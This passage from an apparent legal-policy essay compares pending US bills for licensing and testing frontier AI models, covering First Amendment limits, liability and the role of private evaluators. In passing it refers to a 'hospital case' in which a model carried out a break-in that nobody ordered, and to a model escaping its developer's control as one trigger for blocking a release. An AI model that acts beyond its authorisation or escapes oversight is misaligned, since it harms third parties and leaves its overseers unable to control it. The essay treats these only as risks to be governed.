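The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, because the law classed such software as a weapon. A federal district court decided that his code was speech. An appeals court panel largely agreed in 1999, but limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read, not the object code that a computer runs. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the question is still open.

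In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which no human can read as an argument. It probably also protects text that people use a model to write. Even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, they expect a licensing law to survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, which the government may impose if the procedure is fair. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

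The Supreme Court set out a fair procedure for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after a cinema owner showed a film without the state censors' permission. The censor must decide quickly and, to block a film, must go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. A classified standard with no appeal would probably fail this test. A rule that let a licence expire, and so imposed a ban, whenever an agency fell behind would also be vulnerable.

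A serious review can still be fast. The FDA once spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval, and eight full-time reviewers could work that many hours in a month. Mark and Scher think slow federal rulemaking is the larger obstacle, because an agency may need years to adopt rules for models that companies replace within months. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, since courts are reluctant to find such broad powers in old ones.

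Damages are less of a problem under this doctrine because a court awards them after the harm and doesn't block a release beforehand. If courts did strike down a licensing law, negligence claims would matter more.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several plans for a federal regulator, but none is law. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was one of the first bipartisan attempts to combine safety rules for frontier models with preemption of state laws. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Trahan has since revised that bill without him as a formal partner. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

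Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill. They had not published the text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms that Reuters had learned from aides and others close to the talks. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

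The table relies mainly on those two reports, on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* for the Great American AI Act, and on Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for the three newest bills.

| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government block release? | Binding safety standard? | Civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers, plus a voluntary federal programme | Only by asking a court for an injunction over a violation | Duties to publish and follow a safety framework | Leaves general state law, such as negligence, in place |
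| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Yes | No | No new rule for developers in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, every covered release needs approval | Yes, through the licence | No new rule in the same account |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Yes | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
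| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | In dispute | Yes, but the company can go to court | A duty of care to design against catastrophic risks | Unclear whether victims could sue |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Only for an imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A threshold for blocking a model, not a standard for releasing one | Overrides some state AI laws, with unclear effects on damages claims |

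None of these accounts describes a bargain in which developers get protection from lawsuits for passing a test. The SAFE AI Act draft combines the strictest testing with the most liability. Its liability covers unintended actions, and the break-in in the hospital case, which nobody ordered, looks like one, so a clean test might not help the developer much. In a joint announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

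Of the bills, it would also come closest to meeting the five conditions. Testing would be compulsory, the government would set the standard, and evaluators inside the companies would see much of what developers now keep to themselves. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and the evaluators would still need methods that worked. If they had such methods, Congress could reasonably consider a defence for particular risks.

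MONITOR would make approval compulsory, but private verifiers would do the testing. Schiff had already argued for independent monitors inside every AI company in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. As one critic noted, its July text would use "a single line in the Definitions section" to create the office that runs the system. That office would have 180 days to write most of the rules.

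The Senate talks could produce liability protection without anybody proposing a safe harbour. Negotiators want to create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws. If the final text let only the government enforce the federal duty, and courts read the override as covering negligence claims, the hospital patient's family would lose their state claim and get no federal one. A sentence preserving state claims for damages would prevent this. The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI don't override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

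Anthropic's draft would let officials stop a model only if they found an imminent catastrophe involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic answers that the draft contains sensible policies it has promoted openly since June. Export controls took its best models off the market that same month, so it has an obvious interest in limiting such powers. Such a limit can be fair to companies, but a decision not to block a model under this test would be useless as evidence of reasonable care, because it would mean only that officials had found no imminent catastrophe of these kinds.

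Two other plans are also pending, one older and one more radical. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, with standardised and classified tests (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). The senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, lawmakers including Bernie Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

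Bills that haven't passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Independent evaluators

Most of these plans rely on private evaluators, partly because the government's testing centre is so small. They could help a great deal in meeting the condition of full information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

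People inside a company can see failed internal tests and models that it never plans to release. Limits on publication matter more in a lawsuit than in research. If a report on the model in the hospital case had one redacted paragraph, the family would want to know whether it described a trade secret or an earlier break-in. A statute could deny protection to any developer that won't show the judge the full report. Companies also grant inside access voluntarily, and can presumably decline to renew it.

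Licensing would make evaluators more accountable. Under the July text of FRONTIER, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. This rule gives evaluators a good reason to report problems in writing.

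Payment from developers and immunity from lawsuits both weaken evaluators' incentive to be rigorous. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the July text of FRONTIER would give licensed evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If Congress also protected developers who passed, a careless evaluation could leave a victim with nobody to sue.

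A European medical device case shows why that would be a mistake. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system but did not test the implants, and PIP hid the silicone before inspections. PIP collapsed after the fraud came out, so many women sued the certifier instead, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found that it had been negligent. An AI auditor that checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework could similarly miss a dangerous model.

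The FDA uses private reviewers more cautiously. These reviewers can examine some lower-risk devices for 510(k) clearance, but the FDA makes the final decision, and even that decision doesn't block a claim like Lora Lohr's. Under a similar AI statute, private evaluators could gather the evidence, and a public official could sign a published finding on each risk. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The auditors' reports could be useful evidence in court, but no official will have to adopt their conclusions.
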